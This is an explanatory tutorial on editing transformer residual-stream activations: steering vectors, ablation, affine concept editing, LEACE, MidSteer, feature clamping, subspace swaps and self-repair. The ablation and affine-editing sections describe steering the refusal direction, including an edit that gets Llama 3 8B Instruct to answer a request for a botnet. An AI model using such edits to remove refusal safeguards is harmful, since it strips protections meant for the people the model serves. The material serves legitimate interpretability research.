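# Editing transformer residual-stream activations and testing representations with activation patching

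## The residual stream and how researchers intervene on it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. The model holds a vector of numbers at every token position, and each layer adds something to that vector. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call this vector the residual stream. They learned much of what they know about it by changing the vector partway through a computation, letting the rest of the model run, and measuring how the output changes.

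The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on exactly how the edit changed the vector. The word "add" causes confusion here because the model's own layers can only add to the stream, while an experimenter's code can overwrite it with any values.

### The stream as a sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of the transformer that most of this work adopts. At each position the stream starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token there. Every layer then contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Write x for the stream at one position as it enters a layer, m for the stream between the two blocks, and x′ for the stream as it leaves:

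m = x + Attention(norm(x))

x′ = m + MLP(norm(m))

The stream after the layer is therefore the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output. The attention block takes in more than x, although the notation doesn't show this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention head reads only the streams at the current position and all earlier ones, weights them, and adds the combined result to the current stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own vector, so each head counts as a separate component, as does each MLP block.

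Applying the update layer after layer unrolls the final stream into one long sum. With a for an attention output, f for an MLP output and L layers:

final stream = embedding + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + a_L + f_L

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Ignoring constant biases, its residual stream after the last layer is the sum of 157 terms at each position: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

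So no component can delete what an earlier one wrote. At most, it can read the earlier contribution and add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models, such as MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They raised the possibility that these neurons free up space in the stream.

The norm in the equations is a rescaling step. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalised each block's output, whereas modern ones normalise its input, which is called pre-norm. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Models such as Llama 2 use the simpler RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. With either method, a pre-norm block receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream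 itself stays unnormalised.

RMS normalization divides the residual stream by its root mean square before the next block receives it, so editing one entry can also rescale the others. For example, a stream with only two entries, (5, 5), has a root mean square of 5, so the block receives (1, 1). Adding 30 to the second entry changes the stream to (5, 35) and raises its root mean square to 25, so the block receives (0.2, 1.4). The first value the block receives has shrunk by four fifths, even though the edit didn't change the first entry in the stream.

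After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so one can split each logit into a contribution from every component. Ferrando and colleagues write out this split without the final normalisation. With the normalisation included, the split works only if one holds the scaling factor fixed at its value for that input.

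The plain sum does not describe transformers with several residual streams. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a design with four parallel streams and learned matrices that mix them at each layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model of this type and observed that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. In a multi-stream model, every later layer remixes an early contribution before it reaches the end, so the equations above do not apply unchanged.

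### What additivity does not imply

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and people often cite this as a reason to expect simple edits to have simple effects. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is linear in. The stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so it is linear in those outputs, but it is not linear in the stream at an earlier layer because each later term is a nonlinear function of the stream before it.

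Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v after layer q. One might hope that the stream at some later layer equals its old value plus v, or plus some simple function of v. In general neither is true. Every component after layer q now computes on a changed input, so its own term changes too:

edited later stream = old later stream + v + (changes in all the terms computed after layer q)

Hewitt gives three reasons why the bracketed expression has no simple form: the nonlinearity inside the MLP, the normalisation, and the attention blocks, which draw on other positions. He mainly emphasises the first two. He also points out that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer's output and zero on all the others.

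That last comparison goes a little too far. In a network without residual connections, v does not survive as a separate term, whereas in a transformer it stays in the sum at every later layer unless some component adds something to cancel it. But Hewitt is right that the sum is useful for dividing up an activation the model has already computed, and that it does not predict what an edit will do. He advises judging editing methods by their measured results rather than citing the architecture as support for them.

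### Directions, coordinates and subspaces

An activation is any vector the model computes during a run, including the residual stream. Researchers describe an activation's contents using directions. A direction is a unit vector u (one of length 1), and the coordinate of an activation h along u is the dot product h·u.

If h = (5, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The projection of h onto u is the part of h that lies along u, here 7u = (4.2, 5.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to u, so its coordinate along u is zero. Adding 2u to h raises the coordinate along u from 7 to 9 and leaves the remainder unchanged. It also changes the coordinates along other directions that are not perpendicular to u. For example, the coordinate along (1, 0) goes from 5 to 6.2.

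A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. Projecting h onto a subspace keeps only the part of h inside it. Residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while an attention head typically works in 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with one another.

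### The linear representation hypothesis and probes

Treating a coordinate as the amount of some feature present, such as how positive a film review is, relies on the linear representation hypothesis as well as geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes this hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space.

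*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out others that are. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. They also note that the theoretical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and that this mismatch is unexplained.

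The usual tool for finding such structure is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. The result can depend on how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

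A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the model's activations, but later layers might not use the direction that carries it. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and only an intervention can test the second kind. A full representational hypothesis claims both that the model encodes a specified quantity in a specified form and place, and that later computation uses it.

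Using a probe's weight vector to edit activations raises a further problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe's weight vector and a vector added to an activation are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of equal length. When the activations are rewritten in stretched or skewed coordinates, the two vectors transform by different rules, and they can be equated only after choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

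The best direction for reading a feature from the residual stream can differ from the right direction for changing it. Suppose a two-entry stream encodes two quantities, s and t, as h = s(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8). The linear probe that returns s whatever the value of t has weights w = (1, −0.75). To raise s by one without changing t, however, we add (1, 0) to the stream. Adding the probe's weights instead would raise s by about 1.56 and lower t by about 0.94. The coordinate along (1, 0) doesn't isolate s either, since it equals s + 0.6t.

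### Hooks

Researchers edit activations with hooks, short functions that run at a chosen point in the model's computation. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes named hook points throughout the model, such as on the residual stream after the fifth block or on the output of a particular attention layer. The function receives the activation at that point and can save a copy of it. If the function returns a new array of the same shape, the rest of the model computes from that array instead of the original. If it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a reference page for PyTorch, the machine-learning framework TransformerLens is built on, gives the same rule for the output of any module.

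A hook can add a vector, but it can just as easily set one attention head's output to zero or replace the whole residual stream with one saved from a different prompt.

### The indirect-object task

The running example is the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task of predicting the indirect object in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The task suits intervention work because the answer is a single token and a small change to the prompt changes it. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.

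The standard score is the logit difference, which on this prompt is

logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since the model also assigns probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter test, in which the right name must be more probable than every other token, not just the other name.

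Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to most other scores. A component that makes any name more likely raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the difference. The score is also close to linear in the final stream because, apart from the last normalisation, it is the dot product of the stream with one fixed vector, the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

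The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can rise because the logit for "Mary" rose or because the logit for "John" fell. This matters particularly for edits. If the model starts out favouring "John", an edit that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will raise the difference towards zero and look like progress. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

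### Removing, restoring and writing

Some experimenters remove information to see whether the behaviour depends on it. On the indirect-object prompt, they might replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), and check whether the logit difference falls. Others restore information. They run an altered prompt on which the model no longer favours "Mary", insert an activation saved from the original run (activation patching), and measure how much of the logit difference returns.

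The third aim is to write chosen content into the stream and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The most common method is to add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, at some layer on every input.

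## Adding a vector compared with setting a value

Software hooks can overwrite residual-stream activations as well as add vectors to them, and researchers routinely do both. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on controlling models through their internal representations, but excludes activation patching because it fully replaces a representation.

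The model's own layers only add to the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives this as the origin of the name. The claim that an experimenter's edits only add is true in three narrower senses, which have different consequences for what an experiment can test.

### Editing a component changes one term

Suppose a hook replaces the output of one attention head, a, with another vector, a′. Immediately after that layer's attention block, the stream is

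new stream = old stream − a + a′

Every other term already written to the stream remains, although later components will respond to the change. Setting the head's output to zero therefore subtracts a from the stream rather than setting any part of the stream to zero. If the stream's coordinate along some direction is 5, and the head contributed 3 of that, zeroing the head leaves 2. To bring the coordinate to zero through this head alone, the experimenter would need a replacement output that contributes −2, a value they can only work out from what the other components wrote.

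A hook on the residual stream between two layers acts on the running total, so it can change everything earlier components wrote at that position. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) applies its edits there, at every token position, so that no information can bypass them through the residual connection.

The model's layers can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical paper on what transformers can compute, proves that a feed-forward block can cancel a stored unit vector this way. If a parallel block writes a new value in the same place, the two blocks together in effect overwrite the old value.

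Trained models do something similar. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer transformer in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 together remove 90.7% of the output of one head in layer 0 by writing in the opposite direction. In a normal run, the stream after layer 2's attention contained about 0.12 of the early head's output. When the experimenters prevented the six heads from reading that output, the stream contained 0.91 of it. So the six heads mostly subtract the output they read, and the amount they subtract varies with the input.

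*Deep Delta Learning* (2026) changes the architecture so that layers no longer only add to the residual stream. It replaces the additive update with a delta rule, in which a layer removes some of what the stream already holds along a direction while writing new content there.

### A fixed vector moves every input by the same amount

Overwriting an activation h with a target t has the same result as adding t − h. This added vector depends on h, so it differs from input to input. Adding a fixed vector d cannot move two different activations to the same target, because if h₁ + d = t and h₂ + d = t, then h₁ = h₂.

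A fixed addition also preserves the differences between inputs:

(h₁ + d) − (h₂ + d) = h₁ − h₂

After the same vector is added to every activation, a linear probe can still decode everything it could before, once its constant term is adjusted for the shift. If the experimenter instead overwrites every activation with t, all inputs have the same activation at that layer and position, so a probe there can't tell them apart.

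Take two inputs whose coordinates along a unit vector v are 1 and 5. Adding 4v to both gives 5 and 9. Setting the coordinate to 5 adds 4v to the first input and nothing to the second. The formula for setting the coordinate to t is

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

Because v·v = 1, the new coordinate along v is v·h + (t − v·h) = t, whatever the old coordinate was. The coordinate along any direction perpendicular to v stays the same. The hook has to compute the old coordinate, v·h, first because the amount it adds depends on it.

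The right choice depends on the hypothesis. If v is supposed to encode how positive a film review is, adding 4v to every review tests whether more of v makes the output more positive. It doesn't test whether a value of 5 produces a particular output, because only one of the two inputs ends up at 5. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that a fixed steering vector can be reused across contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to.

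Adding a vector and setting a value can produce similar outputs while changing the residual stream in different ways. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector with a value written into a known 16-dimensional subspace. Both often produced the intended answer, but their changes to the stream had a median cosine similarity of 0.254, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

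### Setting one feature requires knowing where it is

Overwriting the whole vector sets the feature of interest, but it also replaces everything else the stream encodes at that position, such as the identity of the current token. An experimenter who wants to set only that feature has to know which subspace encodes it.

Even with the correct direction, setting a coordinate to a fixed value may not set the quantity we want to control to a fixed value. The two-entry stream from earlier holds one quantity along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), so its coordinate along (1, 0) is the first quantity plus 0.6 times the second. If we set that coordinate to 5, the first quantity becomes 5 on an input where the second is 0, but only 2 where the second is 5.

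The solution is to read with one vector and write with another: measure the first quantity with the probe's weights, (1, −0.75), and then add the shortfall along (1, 0). For reading weights w, a writing direction d and a target t, the general formula is

h′ = h + [(t − w·h) / (w·d)] d

If w and d both equal the unit vector v, this reduces to the earlier formula. Several of the edits below correspond to different choices of w, d and t.

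### Steering vectors and differences of means

The simplest edit adds a fixed steering vector d, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, build d from a single pair of prompts. They run "Love" and "Hate" through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They scale the difference and add it to the stream at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered model with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

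Turner and colleagues compare these vectors to "virtual bias terms". A fixed steering vector acts like a bias, which is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the concept, so many researchers average over two groups of prompts, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two mean activations, the steering vector is the difference of means:

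d = μ₊ − μ₋

Methods differ in the token positions where they add the vector. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes one for refusal (declining a request). It takes candidate vectors from the last token position, selects one, and adds it at every position in the chosen layer. Turner and colleagues add theirs at only some positions.

The subtraction also removes whatever the two groups share, which matters because residual-stream activations don't average to zero. If m is the mean activation over ordinary text, with μ₊ = m + a and μ₋ = m + b, then μ₊ − μ₋ = a − b, and m cancels. Using μ₊ alone as the steering vector would add another copy of m to the stream, and m may be much larger than a.

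### Directional ablation and why zero is not neutral

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

This is the setting formula with t = 0. In the two-input example, it subtracts v from the first activation and 5v from the second, leaving both with a coordinate of zero. (Whether the information has gone from the model is a separate question.)

People often describe this edit as removing a concept, which assumes that a coordinate of zero means the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues object that most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree, and that typical activations often lie far from the origin.

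Suppose the coordinate along v averages 20 on harmless prompts and 24 on harmful ones. Directional ablation sets the coordinate to 0, a value that may not occur in either group. This moves a typical harmless activation by 20, five times the distance between the two averages. Marshall and colleagues describe an earlier procedure, by Arditi and colleagues, that ablates the direction and then adds the difference of means back. Here that gives a coordinate of 4, still far below the harmful average of 24.

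The method Marshall and colleagues propose, affine concept editing, measures from a reference mean instead of from zero. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) With μ₋ as the mean activation when the behaviour is absent, and d = μ₊ − μ₋, the edit is

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + αd

where proj is the projection onto d. In the example, this sets the coordinate to 20 + 4α. At α = 0 the coordinate equals the harmless mean, and at α = 1 it equals the harmful mean. By contrast, α = 0 in plain steering means no edit at all.

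Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten open-weight language models, using Llama 3 70B Instruct to judge whether each response was a refusal. In one example, they asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, in separate prompts, for advice about changing careers and for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With plain steering at α = 1, the model refused both prompts. At α = 0, it gave the career advice and refused to build the botnet, as it does without steering. With affine concept editing, it answered both prompts at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1.

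On this model, harmful and harmless prompts gave nearly the same refusal rate at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, but both values are outside the range that the formula suggests. Setting one coordinate evidently doesn't control the behaviour completely. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the steering vector may be slightly wrong, or that projecting out one direction may leave some of the information behind.

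The zero assumption failed most severely in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Directional ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments, while affine concept editing produced coherent text. The two edits differ only by a constant vector along d, so that constant must account for the difference in output. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. If the reference mean has a coordinate near zero along d, the two edits are almost the same, which is why directional ablation can work well in some models.

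### Reflection and optimal affine edits

Multiplying the subtracted part by a number β gives a family of edits:

h′ = h − β(v·h)v

The edit multiplies the coordinate along v by 1 − β. Ablation is the case β = 1. At β = 2 the edit is a reflection, which reverses the coordinate's sign, so our two inputs go from 1 and 5 to −1 and −5. Reflection doesn't set a value, because the result still depends on the input. It also swaps the coordinates for a concept's presence and absence only if zero lies midway between them. Coordinates of 20 and 24, for example, would become −20 and −24.

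*The EΔ-MHC-Geo Transformer* (2026) proves that this operation preserves the length of every vector only when β is 0 or 2. For values in between, it shortens any vector with a nonzero coordinate along v. The shortening affects the next block, which normalises its input. If the coordinate along v accounts for 36% of an activation's squared length, ablating it leaves a vector 0.8 times as long, and RMS normalisation then makes every remaining coordinate 1.25 times as large as it would have been without the ablation.

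In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) ask when ablation and reflection are the best available edits. They start from LEACE, an erasure method by Belrose and colleagues. LEACE uses edits that replace an activation h with Ah + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. Of the edits that leave zero covariance between the edited activation and the concept's label, it uses the one with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited activations. Zero covariance means that no linear predictor of the label from the edited activations can have a lower squared error than a constant guess.

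Gaintseva and colleagues prove that directional ablation is this optimal edit if the activations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. Under the same conditions, reflection is the smallest edit that reverses the covariance with the label. Residual-stream activations don't have a mean of zero, so neither result applies to them directly.

For a single yes-or-no concept, the general LEACE solution simplifies. Let m be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible), and d the difference of means. Then

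h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d

This has the same form as the formula for reading with one vector and writing with another, with the average reading, w·m, as the target. It therefore handles both problems raised so far: a nonzero mean, and overlap with other features to the extent that the overlap appears in the covariances.

Reflection and its LEACE counterpart, LEACE-Switch, have another limitation, which is that they work in both directions. An edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, the method Gaintseva and colleagues propose, measures how much of the first concept is present and replaces it with the same amount of the second. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the covariances of the activation with the two concept labels, and w₁ = Σ⁻¹σ₁, the edit for one pair of concepts is

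h′ = h + [w₁·(h − m) / (w₁·σ₁)] (σ₂ − σ₁)

The first test used SDXL, an image generator. MidSteer, reflection and LEACE-Switch all turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, however, reflection lowered the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9, and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 53.3, while MidSteer left it unchanged.

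In an experiment to switch toxicity to helpfulness in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at a strength of 5 lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. The simple edit h − β(v·h)v at the same strength raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and reduced the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. These edits acted on the outputs of attention layers, so each changed one layer's contribution to the residual stream rather than the accumulated sum directly.

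"Optimal" here means the smallest average change to the activations, which doesn't necessarily give the best control over behaviour. Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE didn't make control more consistent in their refusal experiments, and in many cases made it worse.

### Scaling an activation

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply activations by a number and add no new vector:

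h′ = (1 + βα)h

They learn a separate α for each location in the model, and β sets the overall strength and sign. Multiplying by 2 turns coordinates of 1 and 5 into 2 and 10. The activation keeps its direction, or reverses it if the factor is negative. A coordinate of zero stays at zero, so scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the activation already contains.

Scaling existing activations takes far fewer parameters than adding steering vectors. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 entries in each activation, Stoehr and colleagues needed 912 numbers to scale the stream once per layer at each token. Learning a separate steering vector for each of those locations takes 1,459,200. On the indirect-object task and on questions about capital cities, scaling did about as well as the vectors at switching the model's answer without disturbing the probabilities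 of other words. The vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of their advantage on new ones, probably because their extra parameters let them overfit.

Doubling the whole stream between two layers weakens the contributions of later layers relative to earlier ones. Normalisation removes the factor of two, so the next block receives the same input as before and adds the same output. That output joins a stream twice as large, so it has less influence on the final prediction.

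Researchers have also tried rotating activations and steering only when some condition holds (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026).

### Clamping a learned feature

The edits so far need a direction found using labelled examples or training on a task. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time, finds many directions without labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

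The encoder computes an activation f_i for each feature, and the decoder adds up the corresponding feature directions d_i:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activation x, and b is a constant. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If an experimenter replaced x with x̂, the edit would discard the unexplained part as well as change the chosen feature.

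To avoid this, one can keep the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Clamping feature j to a value c changes the reconstruction by (c − f_j)d_j, and adding e back gives

x′ = x̂ + (c − f_j)d_j + e = x + (c − f_j)d_j

Clamping adds a multiple of one feature direction to the original activation, and the multiple depends on how active the feature already was. Clamping also uses one vector, the encoder weights, to measure the feature and another, the decoder direction, to change it. It sets the feature's coefficient in the sum to c, but running the encoder again on x′ wouldn't necessarily return c, and the values of other features might change if their encoder weights overlap with d_j.

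Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its observed maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in code. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These results are good evidence that the directions influence the output in the expected way. But the encoder never returns a negative value, and ten times the maximum is outside the observed range, so the edits may have created activations unlike any the model normally produces.

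### Swapping a subspace

An experimenter may know where a variable is stored without knowing what numbers represent its values. The solution is to copy the numbers from another run. A subspace swap, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part from a source run. If P projects onto the subspace, then

h′ = h − Ph + Ph_source

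For a one-dimensional subspace along v, the swap is the setting formula with t = v·h_source. A swap over the entire space replaces the whole vector.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, a method that learns the subspace. The experimenter first writes a simple program that might explain the model's behaviour. For the indirect-object task, the program could have one variable that records whether the repeated name is the first or the second one mentioned, and then output the other name.

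The prompt to edit is the earlier one about John and Mary, where the repeated name, "John", is the first one mentioned. In the source prompt, "Tom and Anne went to the store. Anne gave a bottle of milk to", the repeated name is the second one mentioned. If we copy only the variable's value from the source, the program predicts that the answer to the edited prompt will be "John", the first name mentioned. The original answers were "Mary" and "Tom", so copying the source's answer would not produce the predicted one.

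The search then looks for a subspace where swapping the activations has the predicted effect. It multiplies each activation by an invertible matrix W, exchanges a chosen block of entries, and multiplies by the inverse to return to the original coordinates:

h′ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh + DWh_source]

I is the identity matrix, and D has ones on the diagonal for the entries to exchange and zeros elsewhere. The experimenter decides how many entries to exchange. Gradient descent adjusts W so that the model gives the program's predicted answer a high probability after the swap, while the model's weights stay frozen. The experimenter then tries the swap on new pairs of prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

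The swap takes its values from real activations, so there is no need to guess a target such as zero. But the search selects W to produce the predicted answers, so it may find a subspace that produces them through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Even when both parts of the edited vector come from real runs, the model may never produce that combination itself.

In the table, v is a unit vector, and each row describes the activation at the place of the edit, before later layers respond.

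| Edit | What the experimenter needs to know | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector | A vector and a strength | The size and direction of the change | The resulting coordinate, which depends on where each input started |
| Setting a coordinate | v and a target value | The coordinate along v | Everything perpendicular to v |
| Directional ablation | v | The coordinate along v, at zero | Everything perpendicular to v |
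| Affine concept editing | The mean activations with and without the behaviour | The coordinate along the difference of means, measured from the reference mean | Everything perpendicular to that difference |
| Reflection | v | The length of the activation and the size of the coordinate along v, with its sign reversed | The value of the coordinate, which still varies by input, and everything perpendicular to v |
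| LEACE | Labelled activations and the covariance matrix | One weighted reading for a yes-or-no concept, at its average | All readings whose weights are perpendicular to the difference of means |
| MidSteer | Activations labelled for two concepts and the covariance matrix | The covariance with the first label, which takes the value that the second label had | Activations with an average reading for the first concept |
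| Scaling | A location and a factor | The activation's direction, apart from a possible reversal | Its length, which still varies by input |
| Clamping a feature | A trained sparse autoencoder, a feature and a target value | That feature's coefficient in the reconstruction | The other features' coefficients and the reconstruction error |
| Subspace swap | A subspace and a source run | The part inside the subspace, which now matches the source | The part outside the subspace |
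| Overwriting the whole vector | A replacement vector | Everything at that layer and position | Only the activations at other positions |

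## How later layers and other positions respond to an edit

The output measured after an edit combines the edit itself with the response of every later component.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a hook adds a vector d to the stream at the last token position, partway through the model. (For an overwrite, d is the new activation minus the old one.) Each later block responds to d and to the changes in the blocks before it. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the changes in the outputs of the n later blocks, the final stream at that position changes by

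d + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) borrows terms from causal inference for the two parts of this sum. The direct effect is the change in the output that d would cause if every later component kept its old output. The indirect effect comes from the changes in those components, the Δ terms. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because everything downstream can still respond.

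The edit can reach other positions only through attention. The final stream at those positions doesn't contain d itself, so an edit at an earlier token has no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

The two parts add exactly in the stream, but the final normalisation complicates matters for the logits. Let z be the final stream, σ its root mean square, and u the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", with the learned scale included. The logit difference before the edit is u·z / σ, and afterwards it is

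u·(z + d + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / σ′

where σ′ is the root mean square of the edited stream. Say u·z is 40 and σ is 10, which gives a logit difference of 4. An edit with u·d = −10 would lower this to 3 if σ stayed the same and no later component responded. If the edit also shrinks σ to 9, the result is 30/9, or about 3.33, and a third of the loss has disappeared without any change in a component's output. Conversely, an edit perpendicular to u can halve the logit difference if it doubles σ. Researchers therefore usually calculate direct effects with σ fixed at its value from the unedited run.

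### Self-repair

When an experimenter ablates a component, the Δ terms often cancel part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair, although nothing in the model detects a fault. Later components apply the same weights to a different input.

McGrath and colleagues measured the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

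Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that raised the answer's logit more than it had before the ablation, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less after the ablation. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that it was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. However, the Chinchilla model showed the effect even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout.

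Heimersheim and Nanda use the 70% figure to explain why ablation makes important components look less important. If a component contributes 3 logits directly and an experimenter removes it, later components make up 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 logits, so the measured loss is only 0.9. A component that contributes 1 logit would rank above it if later components didn't compensate for its removal.

The heads that take over are called backup heads. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has three main name-mover heads, which attend from the last position to the correct name and raise its logit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise compensated for the removal, the researchers fixed the backup heads'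 outputs at their pre-removal values, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

Backup heads are hard to find in an undamaged model because removing one may change little. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the undamaged model ranked them correctly 67% of the time.

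### How much repair to expect

An experimenter can't correct for self-repair by assuming that later components always restore 70%. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair in six models from the Pythia family, which all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task and split the result into

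loss at the output = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The suppression comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend back to the name the model already favours and lower its logit. When the ablation weakens the signal for that name, these heads lower its logit by less. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all the other components. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from reduced suppression. Normalisation accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.14.

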